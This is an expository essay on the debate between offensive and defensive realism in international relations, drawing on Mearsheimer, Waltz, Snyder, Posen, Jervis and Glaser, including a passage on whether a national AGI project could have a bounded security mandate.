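# Offensive and defensive realism on whether a state's need for security can be satisfied

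## What do offensive and defensive realists disagree about?

Offensive realism and defensive realism are two theories of how powerful states behave toward one another. Both belong to realism, a school of thought in international relations that explains rivalry and war mainly by the distribution of power among states. Both start from the fact that there is no world government, so states have to protect themselves, which they do by acquiring power, especially military power. The two theories disagree about how much power a state needs to be safe. Offensive realists hold that a great power keeps seeking power until it dominates its region, because nothing less makes it safe. Defensive realists hold that a state can be safe with much less, and that a state that keeps accumulating power usually creates trouble for itself.

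### The common vocabulary

Realists use "anarchy" to mean that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. They do not mean chaos. When Germany signed the Munich agreement in 1938 and then took over what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the Czechs had no police to call and no court that could order the German army to leave. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago and the best-known offensive realist, compares this with life inside a country. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) observes that people who find it odd to think of politics as deadly have mostly grown up where a state keeps order. He adds that people can worry constantly about political violence even when it is unlikely, because the consequences for a victim would be so terrible.

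Anarchy leads to self-help, meaning that a state must provide for its own defense because it cannot count on anyone else to do so. Barry Posen writes in *The Best Defense*, his review of Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), that states arm when they would rather not and ally with countries they loathe. The United States, for example, allied with Stalin against Hitler. Such alliances can be short-lived. Mearsheimer points out that China was an American ally and Japan an enemy in 1945, and that the two had switched places within five years.

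Both theories are mainly about great powers, states strong enough to put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the system. Mearsheimer counts three today: the United States, China and Russia. Great powers care about relative power, meaning their capabilities compared with those of their rivals. If a state expands its army from 100 divisions to 200 while its neighbor goes from 100 to 400, its share of their combined forces falls from a half to a third, and it has more to fear than before.

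A regional hegemon is the only great power in its region, and a global hegemon would be the only great power in the world. Glenn Snyder's *Mearsheimer's World* (2002), another review of the 2001 book, reports that Mearsheimer counts only one regional hegemon in modern history, the United States in the Western Hemisphere. Mearsheimer thinks global hegemony is nearly impossible, unless a state could destroy its rivals with nuclear weapons without suffering retaliation.

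Other states usually respond to such a rise. They may balance, which means arming or allying against the rising state, as France, Russia and eventually Britain did against Germany before 1914. Or they may pass the buck, which means leaving another state to confront it. Stalin tried this in 1939, when he left France and Britain to deal with Germany. France fell the next year, which, according to Snyder, left the Soviet Union to face Germany alone. Buck-passing tempts governments because it takes little effort and because the other two sides may wear each other out.

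A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1989), Kenneth Waltz describes how the first state then sees the response as proof that it was right to worry. His account of the early Cold War includes such a chain. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, the Americans answered with the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance, and the Soviet side answered those with the Cominform (an organization of communist parties) and the Warsaw Pact. Historians still argue over how defensive each of these steps was, but such a chain could occur even if every step were defensive.

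### Where the dispute came from

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist after the Second World War, published *Politics among Nations* in 1948. He saw that people will struggle for power simply because they want the same scarce things and have no authority above them to arbitrate. But, as Waltz recounts, he kept returning to a deeper cause, an *animus dominandi*, or urge to dominate, that he thought was natural to human beings. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how much power is enough, because people want power for its own sake.

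John Herz (1950) argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* that groups living side by side without a higher authority compete for power even if none of them wants to dominate the others. Each has reason to fear attack, so each acquires power to escape the power of the others, which frightens the others into doing the same. Herz also wrote that no group in such a world can ever feel "entirely secure", and much of the later disagreement is about how much weight to give the word "entirely". Arnold Wolfers (1962) thought entire security was a delusion, and he described states so "haunted by fear" that they chase absolute security as "hysterical Caesars".

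Waltz gave the structural explanation its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed only that the system is anarchic and that states want at least to survive. (Realists use "wants" as shorthand here, since Waltz treats each state as a single actor and leaves out its internal politics.) He treated power as a means to survival, and thought a state could have too much of it. Weakness may invite an attack, while great strength may lead other states to arm and combine, so a sensible statesman seeks what Waltz called an "appropriate" amount.

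In an interview with Booth, Wheeler and Williams, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer said that he began as a reader of Waltz and was slow to notice how benign Waltz's world was. He thought Morgenthau was right that states are always looking for chances to gain power, but wrong about why. He thought Waltz had the right kind of cause, the structure of the system, but drew from it advice that the great powers of history had not followed. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer therefore set out to show that fear alone, in states that calculate sensibly, is enough to produce the conduct Morgenthau had attributed to lust for power.

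Both offensive and defensive realists can trace their ideas to Herz. Mearsheimer calls Herz's description of the vicious circle a concise statement of offensive realism, but Snyder thinks Mearsheimer is only partly entitled to claim it. Most versions of the security dilemma describe states that would be content with what they have but compete because they cannot be sure of one another. If every great power is looking for a chance to expand, and knows that the others are too, their fears are correct and there is no dilemma. This objection is a good one, and it affects how much restraint is possible. Two contented states that fear each other might be able to reassure each other by revealing their intentions, which would not work for two expansionist states.

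The debate continues. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) again describes competition among great powers as endemic.

### Satisficers and maximizers

In Posen's account, defensive realists think states struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure, while offensive realists think they continue until they have something like hegemony. He describes the first behavior with the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisfice", which means to stop at an option one judges good enough rather than maximize, or always prefer more. Snyder uses the same distinction to contrast Waltz, who imagines a world of satisficers, with Mearsheimer, who sees only maximizers.

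A state that wants power only as a means to security may still keep seeking more of it, because security comes in degrees. Snyder defines security roughly as the probability that nobody will challenge or violate a state's core interests over some reasonable span of time, and a probability short of one can always go a little higher. So a state needs a reason to stop. It may find its present level of security tolerable, or it may decide that more security isn't worth what it would take to get. (Strictly speaking, a state that stops for the second reason is making a trade-off rather than satisficing in Simon's sense, but both reviewers class it with the satisficers.) Defensive realists think states usually have such a reason well before they reach hegemony, but Mearsheimer disagrees.

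Snyder is puzzled that Waltz and Mearsheimer reach such different conclusions from such similar premises. He suggests that Mearsheimer has an unstated premise that great powers value security very highly, far more than Waltz's states do. Mearsheimer's own explanation is that no state can work out how much power would be enough, now or later. If Snyder is right, whether a state can be content depends partly on how much risk its government will accept, and governments differ in this. If Mearsheimer is right, a change of government would not remove the uncertainty about how much power the state needs.

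Mearsheimer's great powers seek to maximize their power, but they do not attack at every opportunity. They weigh the likely losses, hold back when a rival blocks them, and wait for a better moment. A waiting state looks much like a satisfied one from outside, and Snyder fairly complains that this makes the theory hard to refute. But the distinction is sound, because only the waiting state would act when circumstances improved.

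How states behave is also a separate question from how they would be wise to behave. Both camps accept that Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany tried to dominate their regions. Waltz considers them reckless states that the international system punished, while Mearsheimer thinks they took a calculated risk and lost. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) therefore sees some value in Waltz's theory as an account of how states should behave, but little as an account of how they have behaved. A defensive realist can thus believe that a state could safely stop seeking more power and still expect many states to continue.

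The two camps are also less distinct than their labels suggest. Posen, whom Snyder lists among the defensive realists, grants that defensive realists predict too much cooperation and that anarchy makes states compete harder than a disinterested observer would think sensible. He concludes that states sometimes achieve enough security "to temper, though not terminate" the pursuit of more, which is a third possibility.

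### Four kinds of goal

A government that wants security has to give someone instructions, and it can turn "make us secure" into at least four different ones.

A state's goal may be a fixed deliverable, such as a bomb that works or a man on the Moon. Success then depends only on the project itself. Apollo met its goal in July 1969, and nothing the Soviet Union did afterwards could undo that. Any number of countries can meet such a goal, even at the same time. But states often want a deliverable as a means to something else. The Manhattan Project produced its bomb in 1945, but the United States went on building better ones for decades because it had wanted the bomb for safety, and its safety was still in doubt.

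A second goal is to reach a level of safety that the government judges sufficient, such as having enough nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker. Two rivals can both have such a force. Posen summarizes the defensive realist view that, in principle, all states can be safe at once under some conditions, for instance when geography or technology favors the defender. However, this goal depends on what other states do, and a state that has met it may have to work toward it again if a rival finds a way to destroy its weapons in their silos.

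The government may instead want a margin over a rival. The great sea powers that Posen describes built navies meant to be superior to any possible challenger, and sometimes to all of them together. If two states have power *A* and *B*, and each wants to lead the other by some positive amount *m*, the first needs *A* − *B* ≥ *m* and the second needs *B* − *A* ≥ *m*. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2*m*, which is false. Only one side can have its margin at a time, and to keep it, that side must grow whenever the other does. A state that wants a margin is not necessarily the power maximizer that offensive realists describe, since the margin may be modest and fixed. Mearsheimer reads Waltz as expecting states to aim at being "somewhat more powerful" than their potential rivals. If he reads Waltz correctly, even the moderate states of defensive realism can want margins that they cannot all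 have.

Last, a government may want as much power as it can get. No amount satisfies this goal, because more is always better. In offensive realism, a state eases this pursuit only when it becomes a hegemon, the only great power left in its region. Even then, Snyder explains, it still tries to prevent another hegemon from arising in a neighboring region.

These differences determine when a security project can have a bounded mandate, a mission with a stated condition under which the work is finished and the project stops or shrinks. A fixed deliverable supplies such a condition, provided nobody orders the next item as soon as the first arrives. A sufficient level of safety supplies one if the government specifies the level beforehand and has some way to tell when it has been reached, though the government may later have reason to reopen the project. A margin over a rival can be specified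 just as precisely, but reaching it does not finish the work while the rival is still trying to catch up. An instruction to attain the greatest possible power has no stopping condition short of hegemony.

A national AGI project is a program that a government directs or funds, for national ends, to build AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks (AGI) or far exceeds them (superintelligence). If the government wants this AI for security, then whether a state can ever have enough security affects whether the project could finish its work while rival states remain.

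## Why do offensive realists say that only hegemony is enough?

Mearsheimer thinks a great power cannot be fully secure while another great power is strong enough and close enough to attack it. He derives this from five assumptions. Defensive realists accept most of them, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether his conclusion follows.

### From five assumptions to the pursuit of power

Mearsheimer sets out the assumptions in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* and repeats them in *Conversations in International Relations*, the interview published in 2006:

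1. The international system is anarchic.
2. Every great power has some offensive military capability, so it can hurt the others.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers.
5. Great powers are rational, meaning that they think strategically about how to survive.

Mearsheimer uses "survival" to mean that a state keeps its territory, people and resources, and continues to run its own affairs at home and abroad. A state that hands over a province under threat has therefore lost part of what he means by survival, even if it still exists.

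Although none of the five assumptions makes any state aggressive, together they make states afraid, because each state lives among others that could attack it and might one day want to. A frightened state has no higher authority to call for help (Mearsheimer's "911 problem", after the American emergency number), so its best protection is to be so strong that nobody dares to attack. It can raise its relative power by taking advantage of others whenever it gets a good chance. This applies even to a state content with what it has. Mearsheimer put "tragedy" in his title because great powers that all wanted to be left alone would still have to compete, and might still fight.

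Mearsheimer's interviewers raised Snyder's complaint that there is no security dilemma among states that all mean to expand. Mearsheimer replied that he does not assume such states. The states in his theory may start out as contented as those in Herz's, but the international system makes them act as if they were not. This answers the charge that he assumes aggression from the start, but the practical difficulty remains, because a state has to deal with how its neighbors act, whatever they would have preferred.

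The argument depends on uncertainty about intentions. Waltz claimed to need only two assumptions, anarchy and the wish to survive. In the second part of the interview, Mearsheimer objects that these give states no reason to fear one another, because if every state wants only to survive, and they all know it, none expects an attack. He borrows a comparison from the political scientist Randall Schweller, who observed that the idea of security would mean nothing in a world that had never known crime. For states to fear one another, there has to be some chance that another state is, or will become, an aggressor. Mearsheimer told his interviewers that they would deal his theory a "mortal blow" if they could show that states can communicate their intentions to each other. Realists disagree about whether states can do this.

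Unlike Waltz, Mearsheimer also assumes that great powers are rational. When a state acts foolishly, Waltz can call for a separate theory of foreign policy to explain it. Mearsheimer cannot, and he accepts that every strategically foolish act by a great power counts against his theory, which can accommodate only a few of them. If a great power passes up a good opportunity to expand, he needs to find a strategic reason for its restraint.

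### Why no margin is safe

Waltz could accept most of this and still say that a state should stop seeking power once it has an appropriate amount. Mearsheimer argues that it should continue until it achieves hegemony, based on two further claims about what governments cannot know.

A government cannot tell how large a lead over its rivals would make it safe. Even counting the forces on each side doesn't settle who would win a war. In May 1940 France and its allies had about as many divisions as Germany on the western front, and more tanks, yet France fell in six weeks. It can be hard even to say which states are great powers. Mearsheimer said in an October 2004 interview that the world had three great powers and had never had just one. In his 2025 article he wrote that the United States had been the only great power from 1991 until about 2017. If a specialist can revise his count this much,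 a government can reasonably doubt its own estimate of a safe lead.

A government also cannot foresee how power will shift. A lead that is large enough today may be gone in twenty years because a rival's economy has grown or someone has invented a better weapon. By Mearsheimer's later count, the United States went from having no great-power rivals to having two within a generation.

Mearsheimer concludes that a great power should "achieve hegemony now", and that only a "misguided" state would pass up the chance because it thought it already had enough power. A hegemon does not need to work out a safe margin over the other great powers in its region, because there are none. Peter Gowan, reviewing Mearsheimer's book in New Left Review, compares this with Thomas Hobbes's explanation of why people seek "power after power". Hobbes thought that a person might be satisfied with moderate power but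 could not be sure of keeping even that without acquiring more.

Mearsheimer makes a similar argument about trust. Even if a state's leaders are peaceful and can prove it, ten years later they may have changed their minds or lost office to someone more aggressive, and a rival that had passed up chances to gain power in the meantime would be less able to resist. So he thinks states should keep maximizing power even if they can reveal their intentions. This is hard to reconcile with the "mortal blow", unless he means that states would also have to reveal their future intentions, which he considers unknowable.

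Mearsheimer does not expect states to relax as their lead grows. Snyder points to a passage in which Mearsheimer expects a state with a marked advantage to behave more aggressively than one with strong opponents, "because it has the capability as well as the incentive to do so". One would expect the opposite if each gain in power were worth less to a state than the one before.

### Costs, oceans and nuclear weapons

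In Mearsheimer's theory, states weigh the costs before they expand. He wrote in 1990 that hegemony is rare because the costs of expansion usually exceed the benefits before a state achieves domination. A defensive realist could agree with that.

Mearsheimer told his interviewers that, speaking as an American, his ideal world would have only one nuclear power, the United States, and that he would take away everyone else's weapons "without hesitation" if it were easy. But he saw no way to do it without excessive losses. He opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and would rather have contained an Iraq with nuclear weapons than fought a preventive war. He thought the same reasoning had applied to the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. A state that maximizes power may therefore tolerate a nuclear-armed rival for decades, until new technology lets it disarm that rival with little loss.

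Oceans also limit how far a great power can extend its dominance. Mearsheimer regards armies as the main form of military power because states need them to conquer and hold territory. But armies have great difficulty crossing an ocean to attack another great power, a problem he calls "the stopping power of water". The United States can dominate the Western Hemisphere because the other states there are nearby and none could fight it on equal terms. Mearsheimer thinks it would need far more soldiers than it has, or is likely to get, to dominate the rest of the world the same way. A great power can therefore realistically hope for hegemony in its own region but not over the whole world.

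Posen suspects that Mearsheimer attributes to water limits on conquest that other armies imposed. Imperial Japan, an island power, crossed the sea and conquered much of the Asian mainland because no great power there was in a position to stop it. Britain and the United States used their navies to reach places where the local states were weak. If Posen is right, the main obstacle for a sea power is a strong state on the opposite shore. Regional hegemony could then be too modest a goal for a state with a large enough military lead.

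Mearsheimer thinks a state could achieve global hegemony only through "clear-cut nuclear superiority", the ability to devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. The state would have to be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they were launched, or stop those that were. Without such superiority, two nuclear powers can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first. Mearsheimer thinks this makes war between them especially unlikely, though they might still fight with conventional weapons or use a few nuclear ones to gain an advantage in bargaining. He considers clear-cut superiority improbable, but he defines it by its result rather than by a particular weapon, so any technology that reliably disarmed a state's rivals would qualify. In his theory, great powers refrain from seeking to dominate the world because they can't do it, and such a technology could change that.

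### What a regional hegemon still has to do

A regional hegemon still has to keep peers from arising elsewhere. Mearsheimer explains in *Tragedy* that it prefers other regions to contain at least two great powers, because they will be busy with each other. E-International Relations' *The Mearsheimer Logic Underlying Trump's National Security Strategy* (2025) finds the same aims in the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, which ranks the Western Hemisphere first and Asia second.

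In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Joshua Byun, a political scientist at Boston College, gave his and Mearsheimer's explanation of why a hegemon protected by an ocean should care who dominates the other side. A great power with strong neighbors has to keep most of its forces at home to deal with them. If it defeats or subdues those neighbors, it can send its forces elsewhere. A China that dominated East Asia could arm a country in the Americas that resented the United States, or station troops there, and the United States would again have a military competitor nearby. The United States could do the same to China. Each would know this, so each would have a reason to stir up trouble in the other's region first.

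Byun's example is France's attempt to set up a friendly government in Mexico while the United States was occupied with its Civil War. The United States got the French out after the war. Byun cites the historian Samuel Flagg Bemis, who thought this succeeded mainly because France had to worry about Prussia. France might have stayed longer if it had had no rivals in Europe.

Few realists find the danger as great as Byun and Mearsheimer do. Byun described a workshop in January 2024 where 14 realist experts on American strategy were asked how threatening a hegemon in another region would be to the United States. Everyone except Byun and Mearsheimer answered that it would be moderately threatening at most. Byun also mentioned that Robert Art concluded in 2005 that even if the United States had let Germany and Japan win their regions in the Second World War, neither could realistically have done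 serious harm to American security. Art did not take nuclear weapons into account in reaching this conclusion.

An audience member asked why two hegemons would not simply agree to stay out of each other's regions, since there would be only two parties, each could watch the other, and either could answer a small violation in kind. Mearsheimer replied that great powers "hardly ever cooperate". His 2025 article was more careful, saying that great powers do cooperate when their interests are similar and their security doesn't suffer, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. His better reply to the questioner was that whichever side broke the agreement first could force the other to compete in its home region, so neither would dare to wait. This argument works only if moving first gives a lasting advantage, which the questioner doubted. There have never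 been two regional hegemons at once, so there is no direct historical test. In *The Two-Leviathan Problem*, a book due in February, Byun and Mearsheimer (2027) argue that a world with rival hegemons would be far more dangerous than the present one.

Preventing peers from emerging may not always take much effort. In 2004 Mearsheimer wanted American troops to leave Europe, where he thought the other states could contain Germany by themselves. He wanted to keep troops in Asia because China was rising, and to withdraw most of them if its rise stopped. He also favored sharply reducing the size of the American military. So an offensive realist can advise a regional hegemon to disarm partly, as long as it keeps watching for potential hegemons and is ready to rearm if one appears.

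### Does the conclusion follow?

Snyder thinks the five assumptions lead to aggression only if one adds that great powers value security very highly. Two governments might each face a 2 percent chance of invasion over the next twenty years, which each could halve by spending a further tenth of its national income on defense. One might spend the money while the other accepts the risk. Both live in anarchy, are uncertain of their neighbors' intentions, and may be calculating sensibly, but they differ in how much they would give up for a small improvement in their safety.

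The assumption that survival is a state's "primary goal" can mean two things. It may mean that survival has strict priority, so that a state would give up any amount of anything else to be slightly safer. Mearsheimer's argument needs something close to this. But it may mean only that survival matters more than any other single goal. In that case, a state can reasonably decide that it is safe enough and spend the rest of its money on something else, so the second government may not have violated the assumption.

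Critics who approach the theory from economics object that giving security strict priority over other goals ignores scarcity. Money and labor that go into missiles cannot also go into schools. People usually say that health is more important than almost anything, yet they don't spend their whole income on small improvements to it, because they are choosing between a little more health and a little more of something else. Governments make similar choices. Mearsheimer argues that survival comes before prosperity because a state "cannot prosper if [it does] not survive". This is a good reason to choose survival if a state can have only one of the two, but it doesn't show that a state which is already fairly safe should give up more prosperity to become slightly safer.

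Byun and Mearsheimer have a partial answer to the objection about scarcity, since they treat prosperity as a vital interest in its own right because military power depends on it. A state that ruined its economy by arming would be weaker later, so even a government that cared only about security would limit its military budget. But it would do so to have more power in the long run, and it might never decide that it had enough. The objection concerns governments that also want things other than security, and I think it is sound for those governments.

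Mearsheimer gives survival so much weight mainly because war can be horrible enough to dominate a government's thinking even when it is unlikely. Gowan doubts that great powers usually face destruction. The victors left France whole after Waterloo, Bismarck left the Austrian Empire intact, and Germany kept most of its territory after the First World War. Gowan finds only one great power that its conquerors tore apart, Germany after 1945. He sets aside Hitler's plans for the Soviet Union because Hitler's motives were ideological, but those plans threatened the Soviet state whatever the motive. Mearsheimer's broad definition of survival partly answers Gowan, because it counts losing a province as a failure. But losing a province is much less horrible than destruction, so a government can more easily tolerate a small chance of it.

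Even strict priority for survival would not always justify a bid for hegemony, because the bid may itself destroy the state. Let *p* be the chance that a state is destroyed over some period if it stays as it is, *h* the chance that it is destroyed after becoming a hegemon, and *q* the chance that the attempt destroys it. If the attempt ends either in destruction or in hegemony, it improves the state's prospects only when

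*q* + (1 − *q*)*h* < *p*.

If *p* is 10 percent and *h* is 2 percent, *q* has to be below about 8 percent. Posen counts four bids for hegemony by continental powers since the French Revolution, all of which failed, so a cautious government might well put *q* higher than that.

Mearsheimer can accept this calculation, but he would add that not expanding is risky too, and that *p* may rise as rivals grow. He also argues against defensive realists who think that expansion defeats itself by provoking other states. If it always did, he says, rational states would see nothing to gain and would hardly compete at all. This argument counters the claim that expansion never benefits a state, but not the more moderate claim that its harms usually outweigh its benefits. The case for hegemony as the safest position is therefore stronger than the case for trying to reach it.

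### Great powers that stopped

Posen also points to great powers that seem to have been satisfied with the security they had. Britain brought its armies home from continental Europe after the Napoleonic Wars and again after the First World War, when the United States did the same. Mearsheimer explains their restraint by the stopping power of water, but in each case the armies had already crossed it. Posen thinks the two states withdrew because they had defeated the aspiring hegemon and felt safe, as a defensive realist would expect.

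The United States also stopped short of conquering Canada and Mexico. Mearsheimer explains that by the time it had reached its present continental borders, both had become nations that would have been hard to conquer and govern. Posen finds this restraint surprisingly wise for a state in Mearsheimer's tragic world, though he grants that the United States may already have been too dominant to need the territory. He is less satisfied with Mearsheimer's account of why Britain stayed out of the American Civil War, when helping the South might have weakened a future rival. Mearsheimer says the British expected the North to win anyway. Posen replies that the war was so long and bloody that it is odd that Britain gave up on influencing it.

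Britain is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the claim that only hegemony is enough. It never dominated Europe, and Mearsheimer doesn't think it tried to. The Channel, a strong navy and a divided continent gave it enough safety to leave its neighbors alone for long periods. But this safety depended on Europe staying divided, and Britain went back to war in 1914 and 1939 when Germany threatened to unite the continent by force.

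## Why do defensive realists say that a state can have enough power?

Britain's long periods of restraint are roughly what Waltz would expect of a great power. In a passage that Glenn Snyder quotes, Waltz argues that states care first about keeping their place among other powers, and only then about gaining more power. A state whose position is safe can turn to other goals, such as prosperity or a quiet life. Later defensive realists have tried to explain when a state's position is safe, and why so many states keep expanding anyway.

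### Too little power and too much

Waltz warned that a state can have too much power as well as too little. For example, suppose a state has 40 units of power and each of its three neighbors has 30. None of the neighbors could easily defeat it alone, and it is not strong enough to scare them into joining forces. If it builds up to 70, it could crush any one of them, which gives them a reason to combine their 90 units against it. The state has nearly doubled its power but may be less safe than before. An "appropriate" amount of power, in Waltz's sense, is enough to discourage attack without provoking such a coalition, though he gave no formula for calculating it.

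Waltz found evidence for his view in the way states choose allies. If they wanted as much power as possible, he reasoned, they would join the strongest state and share in its conquests, until one state ruled the world. Great powers seldom do this. Mearsheimer agrees, but he thinks the reason is that the junior partner would have to let the stronger state take most of the spoils, and so would lose relative power. Glenn Snyder finds Waltz's explanation more plausible, because a junior partner might bargain for a proportionate share, or more if its help decided the war.

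Waltz also seems to have thought that attacking other states is a poor way to gain power. Mearsheimer reports that Waltz never recommends going to war for this purpose.

But anarchy alone cannot explain why some states feel safe with small armies while others feel threatened despite having large ones, since all of them live in anarchy. Explaining the difference requires knowing what makes anarchy more dangerous in some places and periods than in others.

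### Jervis's two variables

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asks why, if anarchy is so dangerous, "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that states are harder to destroy than people, and some states much harder than others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore small upheavals on the continent because it would have time to deal with an aggressor who had shown his intentions. Austria had strong powers on several sides and could not safely wait. Its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, which the British rejected. Both governments wanted to preserve the existing order, but only Austria had to threaten others to protect itself.

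Jervis thinks the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether the technology and geography of the time make it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend. Oceans, mountains, forts and trenches all help the defender. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan because its few roads and lack of railroads kept Russia from using its larger army against India.

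The balance affects how much a state has to spend in reply to a rival. Suppose that a state can offset each dollar of its neighbor's new forces with 50 cents of its own. If the neighbor adds $100 million, the state adds $50 million. Those forces worry the neighbor a little, so it adds another $25 million, the state replies with $12.5 million, and so on. The neighbor ends up spending about $133 million and the state about $67 million. The neighbor keeps most of the extra safety it wanted, and the state is about as safe as it was at the start. More generally, if each side needs *r* dollars to offset one dollar, and *r* is less than 1, an initial increase of one dollar leads to total increases of

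1/(1 − *r*²) for the side that began and *r*/(1 − *r*²) for the other.

If *r* is 1 or more, each reply is at least as large as the increase that caused it, and the race has no natural end. Jervis doesn't use algebra, but this reasoning is why he thinks states with reasonable demands can usually avoid an arms race when defense has the advantage.

The offense-defense balance also affects what a state should do in a crisis. If a surprise attack would destroy most of the other side's forces, a government that thinks war is likely has a reason to start it, and each side knows that the other has the same reason. If defending is easier than attacking, a state does better to prepare and wait, which all sides can do at once.

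Jervis's other variable is whether states can tell an offensive military posture from a defensive one. A fort is defensive because it cannot cross a border. The British navy was harder to classify, since it kept shipping lanes open but could also blockade any country that depended on trade. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction was hopeless, because whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes that many cases are unclear. For example, anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

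Still, he thinks some weapons are much more useful for one purpose than the other. In 1940, France needed tanks only because Germany had them, whereas Germany would have needed tanks to break through the French lines even if France had had none. Where such differences are visible, a contented state can arm without alarming its neighbors. It also gets some warning of aggression, since an aggressor has to build the forces for an attack first.

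### Four worlds

The two variables give four combinations, which Jervis calls worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that want only security act like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but states can be safe at the same time if their demands are reasonable |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for it | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

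Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, mainly because of what its leaders believed. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with limited losses, and most governments expected the next war to be similar. They thought whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. Germany's leaders did not think they could simply keep what they had.

Nuclear missiles could produce a similar situation. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles with 20 of its own and still have 80 left. Both governments would then be under great pressure to fire first in a crisis.

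If each missile carries only one warhead, the attacker would use up its entire force to destroy 50 silos. The missiles look the same whether or not their owner plans to attack, but attacking makes no sense. Jervis thinks that for most of history, offensive and defensive postures have also been hard to tell apart and defense has usually been easier than attack. States built strong fortifications but backed them with mobile armies and guns that could also be used to invade. In such a world, a state can often be safe with fewer arms than its rival, and its low spending is some evidence that it does not plan to attack.

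Jervis had to invent an example of a world in which attack is easy but recognizable. Two rivals keep their nuclear missiles on submarines, and both become very good at finding and sinking submarines. Submarine-launched missiles were too inaccurate in the 1970s to destroy many military targets, so a state that wanted only to deter attack could build them and not hunt the other side's submarines. But it would be tempted to hunt them anyway, so as not to rely only on its rival's fear of retaliation. A government sure of its own good intentions might not realize how threatening this would look.

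The clearest case in Jervis's article of a state with enough power arises if the submarines stay hidden, which makes the world doubly stable. Neither side's missiles can destroy the other's, so each side can decide how many surviving warheads it needs to deter an attack, add some for insurance, and stop, even if its rival builds more.

Even this case depends on what governments believe. If they think a larger arsenal gives them a bargaining advantage, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war, the number of missiles the other side has matters again. Jervis thought American officials could weaken the first belief by consistently treating extra missiles as a waste of money. A nuclear force also protects distant allies less well than it protects the homeland, and rivals can still have serious conflicts over those allies.

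Jervis adds that Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons. The claim is surprising because he writes elsewhere in the article that offensive and defensive forces were indistinguishable for most of the period from 1870 to 1914. Perhaps he means that governments would have built recognizably defensive forces if they had understood trenches and machine guns. Either way, Europe was much less safe than its weapons and geography allowed because leaders misjudged them.

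### When security-seeking states behave like aggressors

Defensive realism, at least in Jervis's form, is conditional. Where attack is easier than defense and offensive and defensive postures look alike, states that want only security may behave much as offensive realists predict, arming heavily, expanding when they can, and sometimes striking first. Jervis writes that in the worst of the worlds he describes, such states "behave like aggressors".

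He gives the example of France in 1799, whose leaders wanted to keep the Revolution's earlier gains and sought no new conquests. They believed that only an offensive could break up the coalition against them. Their defensive motive made no difference to France's neighbors.

Geography and alliances can create the same problem. Before 1914, even a contented Germany might have felt it needed to be able to defeat France quickly, because it could not hold off France and Russia together. After the First World War, France promised to defend allies in Eastern Europe, which required the ability to invade Germany. That ability would have threatened even a peaceful Germany.

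Governments also differ in how much security they demand. Just after the war, France was willing to give up more for safety than Britain, and it kept a larger army and reacted faster to German assertiveness. Jervis doubts that it is easy to say which government was right. Demanding a lot of security can provoke needless hostility, but a state that demands little may have too few arms against a real aggressor. A government that insists on near-certainty may feel unsafe even where defense is easy.

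So defensive and offensive realists disagree partly about how common the dangerous conditions are. Mearsheimer thinks that some defensive realists exaggerate the advantage of defense. That advantage is also hard to measure. Most European leaders expected attack to dominate in 1914 and defense to dominate in 1939, and were wrong both times. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts at first thought that anti-tank missiles costing about $20,000 each had made half-million-dollar tanks a bad investment. Further study cast doubt on this, and in 1978 Jervis thought that no firm judgment was possible. A government may have to decide how much power is enough before anyone knows whether a new technology, such as AI, favors attack or defense.

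This uncertainty makes it harder to claim confidently that a state is safe, but it doesn't show that the state should seek hegemony. A government that cannot measure the offense-defense balance also cannot be sure that a bid for hegemony would succeed.

### Cooperation as a form of self-help

Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, argues in *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help* (1994/95) that a state can sometimes make itself safest by cooperating with a rival. Many realists have assumed that states must compete because they must look after themselves, but Glaser holds that self-help requires a state to choose whatever policy makes it safest. He calls his position contingent realism because whether a state should compete or cooperate depends on its circumstances.

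Cooperation is risky because the other side may cheat, but Glaser points out that competition is risky too. A state may lose an arms race, or win it and face a rival so frightened that it is more likely to attack. A state that cares only about its own security should compare these risks, and it has no general reason to think that competing is safer.

Jervis describes a case in which helping an adversary could make sense. Around 1960, some American analysts thought the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer if the Soviets put their missiles in hardened silos. Soviet leaders who expected their missiles to survive an attack would be under less pressure to launch them at the first alarm. The United States would lose some of its ability to coerce the Soviet Union but would be better protected against a war that began by mistake.

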